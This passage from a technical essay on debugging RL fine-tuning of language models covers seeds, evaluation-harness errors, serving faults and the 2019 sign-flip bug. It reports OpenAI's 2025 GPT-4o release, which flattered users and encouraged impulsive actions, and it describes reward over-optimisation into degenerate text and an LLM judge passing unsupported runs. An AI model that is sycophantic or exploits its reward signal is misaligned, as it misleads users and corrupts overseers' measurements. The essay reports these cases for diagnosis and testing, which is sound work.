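A learned reward model has no equivalent pass mark, because nobody knows the highest score a good response can get. A team doing RLHF can run the maths set through the same loop first and then switch to the learned reward, which at least separates faults in the loop from faults in the reward model.

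### Matching OpenAI's learning curves

Another known outcome to test against is a curve already produced with trusted code. Huang and colleagues did this kind of test for two OpenAI pipelines. Both studies are dated, since their models were much smaller than current ones and they used PPO with a value model, but their methods are still useful.

The first reproduced OpenAI's 2019 code for stylistic tasks, which trained GPT-2 to continue a text with positive sentiment or vivid description. Running the original for comparison required eight V100 GPUs with 32 GB each, because the code had no gradient accumulation, ran out of memory on the 16 GB version and used an old release of TensorFlow that didn't work on the newer A100. Part of OpenAI's data had been lost, so Huang and colleagues substituted similar datasets.

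They saved the prompts, responses and rewards from OpenAI's program and replayed them through their own. This removes the randomness of sampling, so any remaining difference comes from the update. The table compares the two programs after two epochs of training.

| Measure | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | New code with PyTorch's Adam | New code with TensorFlow-style Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
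| Clip fraction | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The difference came from a constant in Adam. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the square root of its average squared gradient, and adds a small $\varepsilon$ to avoid division by zero (this is not PPO's clip range). PyTorch adds $\varepsilon$ after correcting the averages for their start at zero, and TensorFlow adds it before. The two agree only if

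$$\varepsilon_{\text{TF}} = \varepsilon_{\text{PyTorch}}\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

where $t$ is the step number and $\beta_2$, usually 0.999, sets how slowly the average of squared gradients changes. At the first step the square root is 0.032, so with the same setting in both libraries, TensorFlow's constant is effectively 32 times larger.

When a weight's gradient and Adam's $\varepsilon$ are both 0.00001, the first update is 50% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 3% in TensorFlow. With the same $\varepsilon$ and a gradient of 0.01, the two updates differ by only about 3%. The difference disappears over the first few thousand steps.

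PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam are both legitimate, and they performed about equally well with the small GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused larger spikes in KL, up to 17.5 in one seed. OpenAI's code adjusts $\beta$ to hold KL near a target of 6, but it can raise $\beta$ by only about 22% over 10,000 of its steps, which is too slow to stop an early spike. With TensorFlow-style Adam, the learning curves were nearly identical to OpenAI's.

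A matched curve shows that two programs behave alike, but it doesn't rule out bugs they share. Huang and colleagues think OpenAI's code has a bug because it shuffles the data with the same seed on every GPU.

Huang and colleagues could not get good results on summarisation with this code. One run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31 an hour, so it cost about $3,000. The reward rose, but one of the outputs they published repeats "We're dating now" over and over and scores 2.09. Another, which at least answers its prompt before running on into unrelated text, scores −0.48.

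In the second study they returned to summarisation, with a rewritten pipeline and Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They ran PPO with four seeds per size, using $\beta = 0.05$ and the same learning rate throughout. Each run used a million responses, about 8.6 passes over the prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models also beat a 1.3-billion model that OpenAI had released.

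The second study is a weaker test of the code than the first. Its base models and learning rate differ from OpenAI's, so the curves cannot match point by point. Huang and colleagues reproduced the trend that larger models do better, but a program with a modest fault could also produce that trend.

Training was unreliable at the smallest model size. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised the reward model and produced the run-together words described earlier. A team that tried only one seed could have seen the pipeline either work or fail with the same code and settings.

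The pipeline in this study gives −1 to any summary that never reaches an EOS token, because such a summary has no valid reward-model score. This discourages unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher, which is worth testing in any RLHF pipeline. In two of the published samples, the SFT model's finished summaries score −3.4 and −4.0, so early in training an unfinished summary could receive a higher score than a finished one. The final policies did learn to stop, probably because their finished summaries scored well above −1.

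Summary length can also affect the win rate. Reward whitening, which rescales the rewards within a batch, lowered the win rate, but it also made the summaries shorter, and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often. Among summaries of similar length, the difference in win rate mostly disappeared.

More recent work tends to compare frameworks that are still in use, as Qi and colleagues did with verl and Oat, and as Limozin and colleagues did for SFT. This avoids the old hardware, but neither framework is a trusted standard, so if their results differ, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

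### How many seeds a comparison needs

Any comparison between two versions of the loop has to allow for luck. If final scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds, the number of runs per version needed to detect a true difference $\delta$ is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Verma recommends 16 seeds per version to detect a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 5 points. Few teams can do 99 runs of anything large. The number of seeds needed is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so reducing the noise helps a lot. In one of Verma's comparisons, a setting with a third of the spread needed about 6 seeds instead of 56. Verma also withdrew an earlier claim that a 4-bit number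 format caused no loss of quality, because the claim rested on one seed.

Adding test questions does not replace running more seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one language-model recipe with only the seed changed, and the variance between runs was about twice what the usual error bar, based on the number of test questions, implies. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in a grid world, needed 43 seeds to detect a 5-point gap, and evaluating each run three times reduced the number of seeds needed only to 36. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trains language models by reinforcement learning, counts each seed as one observation, no matter how many questions the test contains.

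The same paper pairs runs that share a seed and calculates how often randomly assigning signs to the differences would give a total at least as large as the observed one. With five pairs, the two-sided probability is 2/32, or about 6%, even if one version wins every time. A result below 5% therefore requires at least six pairs.

Very small samples can also look more certain than they are. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark of simulated control tasks, the average uncertainty interval shrank from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks it was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree. In a 2021 analysis of Atari games described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons based on five runs per game classified a useless change as an improvement more than half the time.

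Showing that a change prevents collapse is harder still, because each run gives only a yes or a no. *Memory or a Clock?* needed 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learned a task. Suppose two of four runs collapse, the team changes something, and none of the next four collapse. If the change had no effect, two collapses placed at random among the eight runs would both fall in the first four 21% of the time.

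A practical way to test code is to use tasks on which a fault makes a large difference. If a broken loop stalls near 75% on the sanity-test set and a working one reaches 99%, two or three seeds each are usually enough to tell them apart. Detecting small gains requires the larger budget.

### How correct code fails

A loop can pass all these tests and still fail on the real task, because the method has its own failure modes. Three are common, and the curves below follow from how each one works.

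| Failure | Entropy | Rewards within a group | KL and clip fraction | Reward curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | Falls quickly towards zero | Become more alike as responses do | Often low after the fall | Rises, then stalls early |
| Advantage collapse | Changes little | Equal in most groups | Low | Flat |
| Excessive updates | Jumps up or down | Vary | Jump together | Drops suddenly |

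Entropy collapse is caused by a feedback loop. The policy samples its most probable responses most often, so when they succeed, the updates reinforce them most often and make them even more probable. For a choice between two tokens, entropy falls from 0.69 nats when they are equally likely to 0.06 nats when the odds are 99 to 1. By then, most responses in a group are nearly the same and their rewards match, so the policy gets little information about alternatives.

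PPO's clip can make this worse. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a successful token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip stops the update from raising it further, while one at 0.80 can rise to 0.96. Some recipes therefore raise the upper limit, and Qi and colleagues use 0.28 instead of 0.2, but this may not be enough. In the first version of Verma's search agent, entropy collapsed by about step 30, and in the next two it exploded. Raising the upper limit in the fourth version did not solve the problem. The fifth used Clip-Cov, which leaves some of the tokens that reduce entropy fastest out of the update, and the swings in entropy then became smaller over time.

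Some loss of entropy is expected, because the method trains the policy to favour better answers. Repeated sampling shows whether the policy has become less likely to find some correct answers. In one of Verma's comparisons, accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three.

In advantage collapse, the responses within most groups get equal rewards, so those groups provide no training signal. Verma recommends tracking the share of such groups alongside a held-out score. If the reward is flat but rewards still vary within most groups, the model may be learning and the reward curve may lag behind, by 50 to 100 steps in Verma's own runs. If the reward is flat, most groups have equal rewards and the held-out score isn't moving, waiting won't help and the team should change the data or the reward.

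A run can still learn when a high share of its groups are unanimous. One of Verma's maths runs, on a 32-billion-parameter model, logged zero loss on 70% of its steps and learned steadily from the others. Logged loss is a poor measure of whether a batch provides a learning signal, because it can also be zero on the first gradient step of an informative batch. The gradient norm or the share of unanimous groups is a clearer measure.

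Updates are excessive when the learning rate is too high or when too many gradient steps are taken on one batch. The clip only partly prevents this. All ratios are 1 at the first step, so the clip cannot limit that step. If the step raises the ratio of a token with positive advantage to 3, the clip then removes the token's gradient, which stops the ratio from rising further but doesn't lower it. A policy damaged in this way then generates the next batch of training data.

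Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, produced this kind of failure deliberately. They trained a simulated running robot with three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, which had reached similar scores, and briefly raised the learning rate in each. PPO collapsed and never recovered, while SAC and TD3 stayed stable. SAC and TD3 learn from a store of past experience, which may be why one bad update did less harm. Training a simulated robot is very different from training a language model, but the result shows that one oversized update can permanently ruin a PPO run without any bug. Zhang and colleagues also found that several internal measurements drifted together before the collapse. They identified this drift only in finished runs, so it has not yet been tested as a warning sign during training.

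## Testing the evaluation

Every gate depends on a measurement, such as held-out accuracy, a win rate or the share of tool calls that parse. The software that produces it, called the evaluation harness, formats each prompt, runs the model, extracts the answer and scores it. An error in any of these steps looks like a change in the model, and a team that trusts the score may promote a bad checkpoint or spend weeks repairing a training recipe that was working.

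### Sampling error

Even a perfect harness gives a noisy score, because a test contains only some of the questions it could have contained. If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the test has $n$ questions drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side of the score by about

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, $h$ is 16.3 points with 36 questions, 9.8 with 100, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions.

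Verma first chose checkpoints of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking, but the best version of the agent still ranked first.

Luck can explain drops of this size. A score of 66.7% on 36 questions means 24 correct answers, only four more than a model with a true accuracy of 55.6% would average. A fall in both scores is also expected, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky checkpoints. If ten checkpoints with a true accuracy of 50% were each tested on a different random set of 36 questions, the best score would be about 13 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for sets of 500.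 Giving every checkpoint the same questions makes the ranking more reliable, but an easy set still inflates all the scores.

Verma now uses 500 questions and argues that this is enough to detect a 5-point gap between two checkpoints, since each score has a margin of error of ±4.4 points. That is too optimistic if the scores are independent, because the margin of error for their difference is ±6.2 points.

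### Comparing models on the same questions

A paired comparison can detect smaller gaps. Both models answer the same questions, and the team looks only at the questions where one is right and the other is wrong. If the new model alone is right on $b$ questions and the old model alone is right on $c$, McNemar's test uses

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If the models are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, and $z$ falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

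Suppose the old model gets 250 of 500 questions right and the new one gets 270. If the scores were independent, this 4-point gap could easily be chance. But if the models disagree on only 60 questions and the new model is right on 40 of them, $z$ is 2.6, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. If they disagree on 200 questions and the new model is right on 110, the gap is still 4 points but $z$ is only 1.4. Pairing therefore helps most with models that make similar mistakes, such as two checkpoints from one run. For scores that aren't simply right or wrong, we can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the questions with replacement and recalculates the difference each time.

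Pairing also shows how small some gains are. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 90.5% on 200 grade-school maths questions and its base model scored 89.5%, a difference of two correct answers. Even if the models disagreed on only two questions, both disagreements would favour the same model half the time by chance.

Even a significant result compares only two checkpoints, and comparing their training recipes still takes several seeds.

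Some differences between evaluations are too large for sampling error to explain. Verma evaluated the best version of the search agent twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Even if each evaluation had used only 500 questions in total, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The cause might be the data split, the tool description, the answer extraction, the checkpoint directory or the state of the search index. Verma hasn't found out which, so treats the ranking as supported but the absolute score as unknown.

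### Errors in the harness

A single default setting can change a score by more than most training methods do. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a study of models fine-tuned to reason in Greek, tracked the fallback rate, the share of responses without the final answer line that the prompt requested. For one SFT model the rate was 24%. When the researchers later evaluated a version trained further with reinforcement learning, they re-evaluated the SFT model the same day, and its rate was 1.1%.

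They first rescored the SFT model's old outputs with the current scorer and got 24.1%, so the outputs had changed, not the scorer. The harness did not set the reasoning mode, and the chat template turned reasoning off by default. The evaluation had run for four hours on four GPUs, generating direct answers and saving them in files labelled as reasoning runs, with no crash or warning.

Without the fresh baseline, the researchers might have compared the new model's direct answers with the old model's reasoned answers and attributed the whole difference to reinforcement learning. In the corrected comparison, the fallback rate fell from 24% to 2.5%, so the faulty comparison would probably have shown the right direction of change, but only by luck.

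Earlier errors in the same project produced false findings. One scorer used the last option mentioned anywhere in the response instead of the one on the requested answer line. If a model chose B and then explained why C was wrong, the scorer recorded C. This penalised long-winded models and gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test. In another case, all 12 fine-tuned models seemed to have lost about 3 points in common sense. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions but requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models were 1.7 points ahead.

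Harness errors can also affect one model more than another. Dent (2026), in *HealthCraft*, describes a simulated emergency department in which a model uses software tools to carry out 195 tasks. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. Dent fixed six bugs after circulating an early set of results:

- The evaluator dropped some of the qualifiers when it read the arguments of tool calls.
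- The tool descriptions shown to the model did not match what the server accepted.
- Some patient records lacked links that the criteria required.
- Some prompts included the policy text twice, which pushed clinical information out of the model's input.
- If the full set of 370 medical conditions failed to load, the software silently used five.
- The transfer tool marked a patient's transfer as complete before it logged the receiving hospital's acceptance.

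| Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8% | 24.8% | 0.730 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 12.6% | 0.264 | 0.546 |

Claude leads on both measures before and after the fixes, although Dent says they coincided with a "qualitative re-ordering" of the models. Its lead fell from 22 points to 12 on pass rate and from 0.47 to 0.09 on reward. Dent says the tool bugs mainly hurt GPT-5.4, which followed the documented parameter names literally, while Claude adapted when it received an error message. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Dent made all the fixes together.

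Rescoring the saved runs with the corrected evaluator changed 611 verdicts on individual criteria, 602 of them from satisfied to unsatisfied. These changes reflect only the scoring errors. Faults in the tools also changed what the models did, and rescoring cannot show what they would have done with working tools.

A language model judges many of the criteria in *HealthCraft*, and this judge also needs testing. For 44 criteria, Dent replaced the judge with a check of the tool log, and the two methods agreed on 76% of 264 verdicts. In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the judge had passed a run although the log contained no successful call to the required tool. At first, the log check also wrongly accepted malformed tool calls as genuine attempts to place an order.

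### Faults in serving

Faults in the software that serves a model can also make the model seem worse to users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From 5 August, a routing error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it more common. It affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again with follow-up requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

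A configuration error on 25 August affected servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might have an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip. To choose each token, the TPU servers used a fast approximate method of finding the most probable candidates, and the compiler bug sometimes made this method drop the most probable one. Anthropic's engineers had seen tokens disappear in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper compiler bug. The bug appeared or not depending on the batch size, the operations that ran before it and even whether debugging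 tools were on.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Sampling error also helps explain the miss. If misrouted responses were 20 points less accurate, average accuracy would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. A 500-question test with a confidence interval of ±4.4 points would be unlikely to detect even the larger drop, and a test that bypassed the production router could not detect any drop. User complaints were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

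Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. A test for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive than an accuracy benchmark. If a working model almost never writes Thai in answer to an English question, a handful of cases in 100,000 responses is enough to warrant investigation.

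A similar episode followed in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code for six weeks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three product changes caused the problems, and the model's weights were unaffected. One change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026).

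### The GPT-4o release

A gate can also fail when the harness and servers work. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports no bug. Training had made the model sycophantic, and OpenAI approved it for release.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change alone could not reveal this effect, which is a reason to repeat the behavioural tests on the combined model.

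Offline evaluations of the combined model, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had research under way on related problems. OpenAI launched the model because the user results were positive, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

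The A/B tests gave weak evidence because they used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on both the reward and the tests. Testing with more users would have reduced the sampling error but not this bias.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the episode, reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

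OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI didn't give thresholds for the new tests in its account. One way to build such a test is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with the user stating a wrong opinion, and count how often the model switches to the wrong answer. The previous release's switch rate then provides a baseline for deciding whether to block the launch.

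### Tracing a change in a score

When a score changes unexpectedly, the Greek study's method can narrow down the cause. The team needs the old model, its saved outputs and its recorded score. The team first rescores the saved outputs with the current scorer. It then has the old model answer the questions again with the current harness and scores the new answers.

| Score of the saved outputs | Score of the regenerated outputs | Where to look |
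|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The new model, since the harness gives stable results |
| Unchanged | Changed | The template, decoding settings, serving software or loaded weights |
| Changed | Changed by the same amount | The scorer |
| Changed | Unchanged | Both the scorer and the generation, with effects that cancel |

"Unchanged" means something different in each column. Rescoring with a deterministic program should reproduce every verdict exactly, while regenerated answers will vary a little, especially if the software samples them at random. The team should regenerate the baseline on the same day as the new model's evaluation, because a library update between the two runs can change the results. One of Verma's results failed to reproduce because of such an update, and the difference initially looked like variation between seeds.

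These reruns detect changes, so they cannot catch a scorer that was wrong from the start. To catch one, an engineer can write perhaps 30 responses with known verdicts, including a correct answer followed by a discussion of the wrong options, a response cut off before the answer and an empty one. The set should follow the conventions of the language being tested. The scorer in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* read 17.500, the Greek way of writing 17,500, as 17.5. This affected only 5 of 1,100 maths answers, but tests written in English would not have caught the error.

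The chat template and decoding settings are part of a test's definition, and the harness should set each one explicitly. In one of Verma's comparisons, a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its base by 16.7 points when both picked the most likely token at every step, but lost by 23.6 points with reasoning turned on. In another evaluation, a model looked broken because a 512-token limit cut off its reasoning before the answer. For each score, the team should record the template, reasoning mode, temperature, token limit, answer-extraction rule, software versions and exact evaluation script. Counting truncated responses and empty reasoning traces before scoring would have exposed the 512-token limit and the Greek study's disabled reasoning.

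The base model needs to be run through the same script as the trained version, because any published score for it probably comes from another team using different settings. The main metric, like the thresholds of a gate, needs to be fixed in advance. When Verma compared ways of stabilising an MoE model, one method led on held-out accuracy at step 40 and another reached the highest training reward within 100 steps, so choosing the metric afterwards would have determined which method came out ahead.

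Finally, some tests must never guide training. In the Greek study, 175 of 450 logic questions shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with the training data. Removing these questions changed the models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, so the overlap had distorted the ranking as well as the scores. The maths test had a subtler problem that a search for shared text would not have found. The researchers had translated some of its questions with a model from the same family that wrote their training data. Although the questions were new, the fine-tuned models had already learned the translating model's style. They scored slightly higher on these questions than on 250 translated by people, while the base model scored 4.9 points lower.

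When a team uses a test set to choose a checkpoint, the chosen checkpoint's score on that set tends to be too high, even if the questions never enter the training data, because selection favors checkpoints that happened to do well on those questions. The team can choose the checkpoint with one set and keep another for the final pass-or-fail test. If the checkpoint fails that test and the team adjusts the training recipe in response, the second set has also influenced training, so the next candidate needs new questions for its final test.

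## Why algorithmic and infrastructure causes are hard to tell apart

A sound evaluation can show that a run has failed, but the team still has to find out why. Algorithmic causes, implementation errors and infrastructure faults are all defined by comparing the actual run with one that computes the intended method exactly. In practice nobody has that ideal run, and for some failures the comparison has no clear answer even in principle.

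### Three hard cases

The cases below are invented, as are their numbers. The first is the choice between averaging the loss over responses and over tokens, which GRPO shares with SFT. With $G$ responses, $T_i$ tokens in response $i$ and a loss of $\ell_{i,t}$ on each token, two common choices are

$$L_{\text{response}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ell_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}$$

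If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, $L_{\text{response}}$ gives each token in the long answer a tenth of the weight of a token in the short one. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, and responses may grow longer over the run.

If the team chose $L_{\text{response}}$, this growth has an algorithmic cause, because correct code would produce it too. If the team wanted $L_{\text{token}}$ but a library default applied $L_{\text{response}}$, the same growth comes from an implementation error. The code and the curves are identical in both cases, so we can't distinguish the two causes under these definitions without a record of what the team intended.

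In the next case, a rounding difference between the rollout engine and the trainer matters only at a high learning rate. The table shows the share of runs that collapse.

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engines agree exactly | 2% | 5% |
| Engines round differently | 4% | 70% |

If the two effects added up, the bottom right cell would be 7%. The other 63 points come from the combination. Exact computation would prevent most of the collapses, so by the definition they are not algorithmic. But lowering the learning rate, which is a setting of the algorithm, would prevent just as many. It is therefore more useful to ask which of the two is easier to change than which is the cause. Calling the rounding a fault is also odd, since both engines may be working as designed.

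A simple model shows how such a combination can arise. Suppose training pulls some quantity back towards its best value with strength $\lambda$, while rounding adds a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each gradient. At a learning rate of $\eta$, the quantity wanders around its best value with a standard deviation of

$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\lambda\,(2-\eta\lambda)}}$$

With $\lambda = \sigma = 1$, $s$ is 0.10 at a learning rate of 0.02 and 0.58 at a learning rate of 0.5. If the policy collapses once the deviation passes 0.5, the run with the lower learning rate will almost never collapse, while the other soon will. Neither would collapse without rounding error. Real runs also have sampling noise, which exact arithmetic doesn't remove.

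In the last case, the system stops any response that takes more than 60 seconds and gives it a reward of 0. Short answers always finish and are right 50% of the time, so their average reward is 0.50. Long answers are right 80% of the time, but on a busy cluster half of them time out, so their average reward is 0.40 and training favours short answers. On a quiet cluster only 10% time out, so long answers average 0.72 and training favours them instead. Training favours short answers whenever more than 37.5% of long answers time out. The same code with the same settings can therefore train two different behaviours, depending on how busy the cluster is.

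An engineer who looks only at the end of the run will also miss this failure, because the time-outs disappear and the reward rises as the policy learns to write short answers. The time limit is part of the intended reward if the product needs an answer within a minute. But if an operator added it to free up stuck machines, an infrastructure setting has accidentally become part of the reward. A token limit would at least behave the same way on every cluster.

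Writing down the method before the run, including the averaging rule and every limit that can affect the reward, settles the first and last cases. The rounding case remains unclear because the failure depends on both the rounding and the learning rate.

### The 2019 sign error

A coding error can also produce exactly the behaviour of a badly chosen reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way, the sentiment task that Huang and colleagues later reproduced. For one response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the intended total was the reward model's score $r$ minus a KL penalty:

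$$R = r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the original language model.

Then someone reorganised the code, and the change flipped the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, that alone would usually produce incoherent text. Flipping the whole of $R$ would pay the policy for moving away from ordinary language. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The paper doesn't print the code, but the two flips probably cancelled for the KL term and left

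$$R_{\text{bug}} = -r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

This explains why the text stayed fluent. The best policy for the intended total multiplies the original model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, while the best policy for the faulty total uses $e^{-r/\beta}$ instead. Both only reweight text that the original model could already produce. In an invented example, the original model writes a friendly continuation 95% of the time and a hostile one 5% of the time, with scores of 1 and −1 and $\beta = 0.5$. The correct policy writes the hostile one 0.1% of the time and the faulty policy 74% of the time. Nonsense with a tiny probability under the original model stays very unlikely under both policies.

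The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. Explicit text therefore had the lowest scores of any fluent text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The labels were correct, but the policy was being trained to produce what people disliked most, so more careful labelling would have made the model worse.

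The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, could have prevented this by letting any labeller halt training. The usual training curves might not have revealed the problem. In the paper's sentiment experiments, the software adjusted $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at 10 nats, so the KL curve could have looked normal. The reward curve would have risen if the logged reward had the same reversed sign. Reading a few samples would have exposed the problem at once, and the toy reward described earlier would have exposed it before the run.

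The error was in the code, but the samples alone would also fit other causes, such as labellers misreading the instructions and picking the worst continuation each time. Faults were also harder to locate because, in the version that collected labels during training, data collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation ran together, so a bug in one broke all three. Ziegler and colleagues could often debug the system only by switching to a separate job, such as training the reward model alone. They concluded that collecting labels in batches, with the reward model frozen while the policy trains, would make diagnosis easier.

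### Why a remedy that works doesn't identify the cause

When a run collapses, teams often try remedies until one of them works and then name the cause after the remedy. If a lower learning rate saves the run, they conclude that the learning rate was too high. The case against this inference has three premises:

1. Different causes can produce the same symptom.
2. An infrastructure fault can change the objective that training optimises.
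3. A change to the algorithm can suppress the symptoms of an infrastructure fault.

If all three are true, the success of a remedy leaves the cause open.

There is good evidence for the first premise. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, examined 308 fixed bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI. Almost every type of root cause could produce each of the four most common symptoms, which were crashes, incorrect results, failed builds and poor performance. Even with each bug report and its fix in front of them, two researchers reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.5 in their first formal round of labelling (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It rose above 0.8 after they clarified the criteria. Wang and colleagues, who built the pruned proxy models described earlier, also report that in reinforcement learning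 on Huawei's chips, similar symptoms came from different causes and one cause could produce different symptoms.

Engineers can learn more from several curves together than from any one of them, and entropy collapse and excessive updates do leave different patterns. But a pattern identifies what went wrong inside the training loop and may not show why. In one DeepSpeed bug that Yu and colleagues describe, the code updated the learning-rate schedule after the optimiser had taken its step, so the optimiser used its default rate, such as 0.001, instead of the scheduled one. Because the learning rate really would be too high, the curves would look exactly like those from a run configured that way, even though the configuration file would show the right value.

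The second premise follows from a short calculation. Suppose the rollout engine samples responses from a distribution $q$, while the trainer computes gradients for $\pi_\theta$. For REINFORCE, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the update a perfect system would make with every advantage multiplied by $q/\pi_\theta$. If the rollout engine produces a response 20% more often than the trainer's probabilities imply, that response's advantage is multiplied by 1.2. The fault therefore acts like a different reward. The time limit has the same effect without any rounding.

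A team can't assume that a small average error is harmless, even though all training involves rounding and most runs survive it. Errors unrelated to the advantage mostly average out, but errors that vary with the advantage push the policy in a consistent direction. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found a distortion of this kind, which differed between tokens with positive and negative advantages.

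The same study supports the third premise. Combining existing corrections to the training algorithm brought a faulty system's run close to one with no mismatch, even though the mismatch between the two engines remained. Similarly, in the rounding example, a lower learning rate stops the collapses without changing the rounding.

If the run now works, it is sometimes reasonable to stop without fixing the underlying fault. But corrections that discard or down-weight rollouts also lose useful data, and a lower learning rate slows training. The team has also tuned the remedy to a fault of a particular size. If longer responses or a software update make the fault worse, the collapse may return long after the team believes it has solved the problem.

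A fix that works can be evidence of what caused a training run to fail, if the fix is specific enough. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites work in which corrections that help with stale rollouts, such as PPO's clipping, failed when the training and inference engines disagreed numerically. If clipping saves a run, that is some evidence that stale rollouts were the problem. The strength of such evidence depends on how often the fix would have worked if the cause had been something else.

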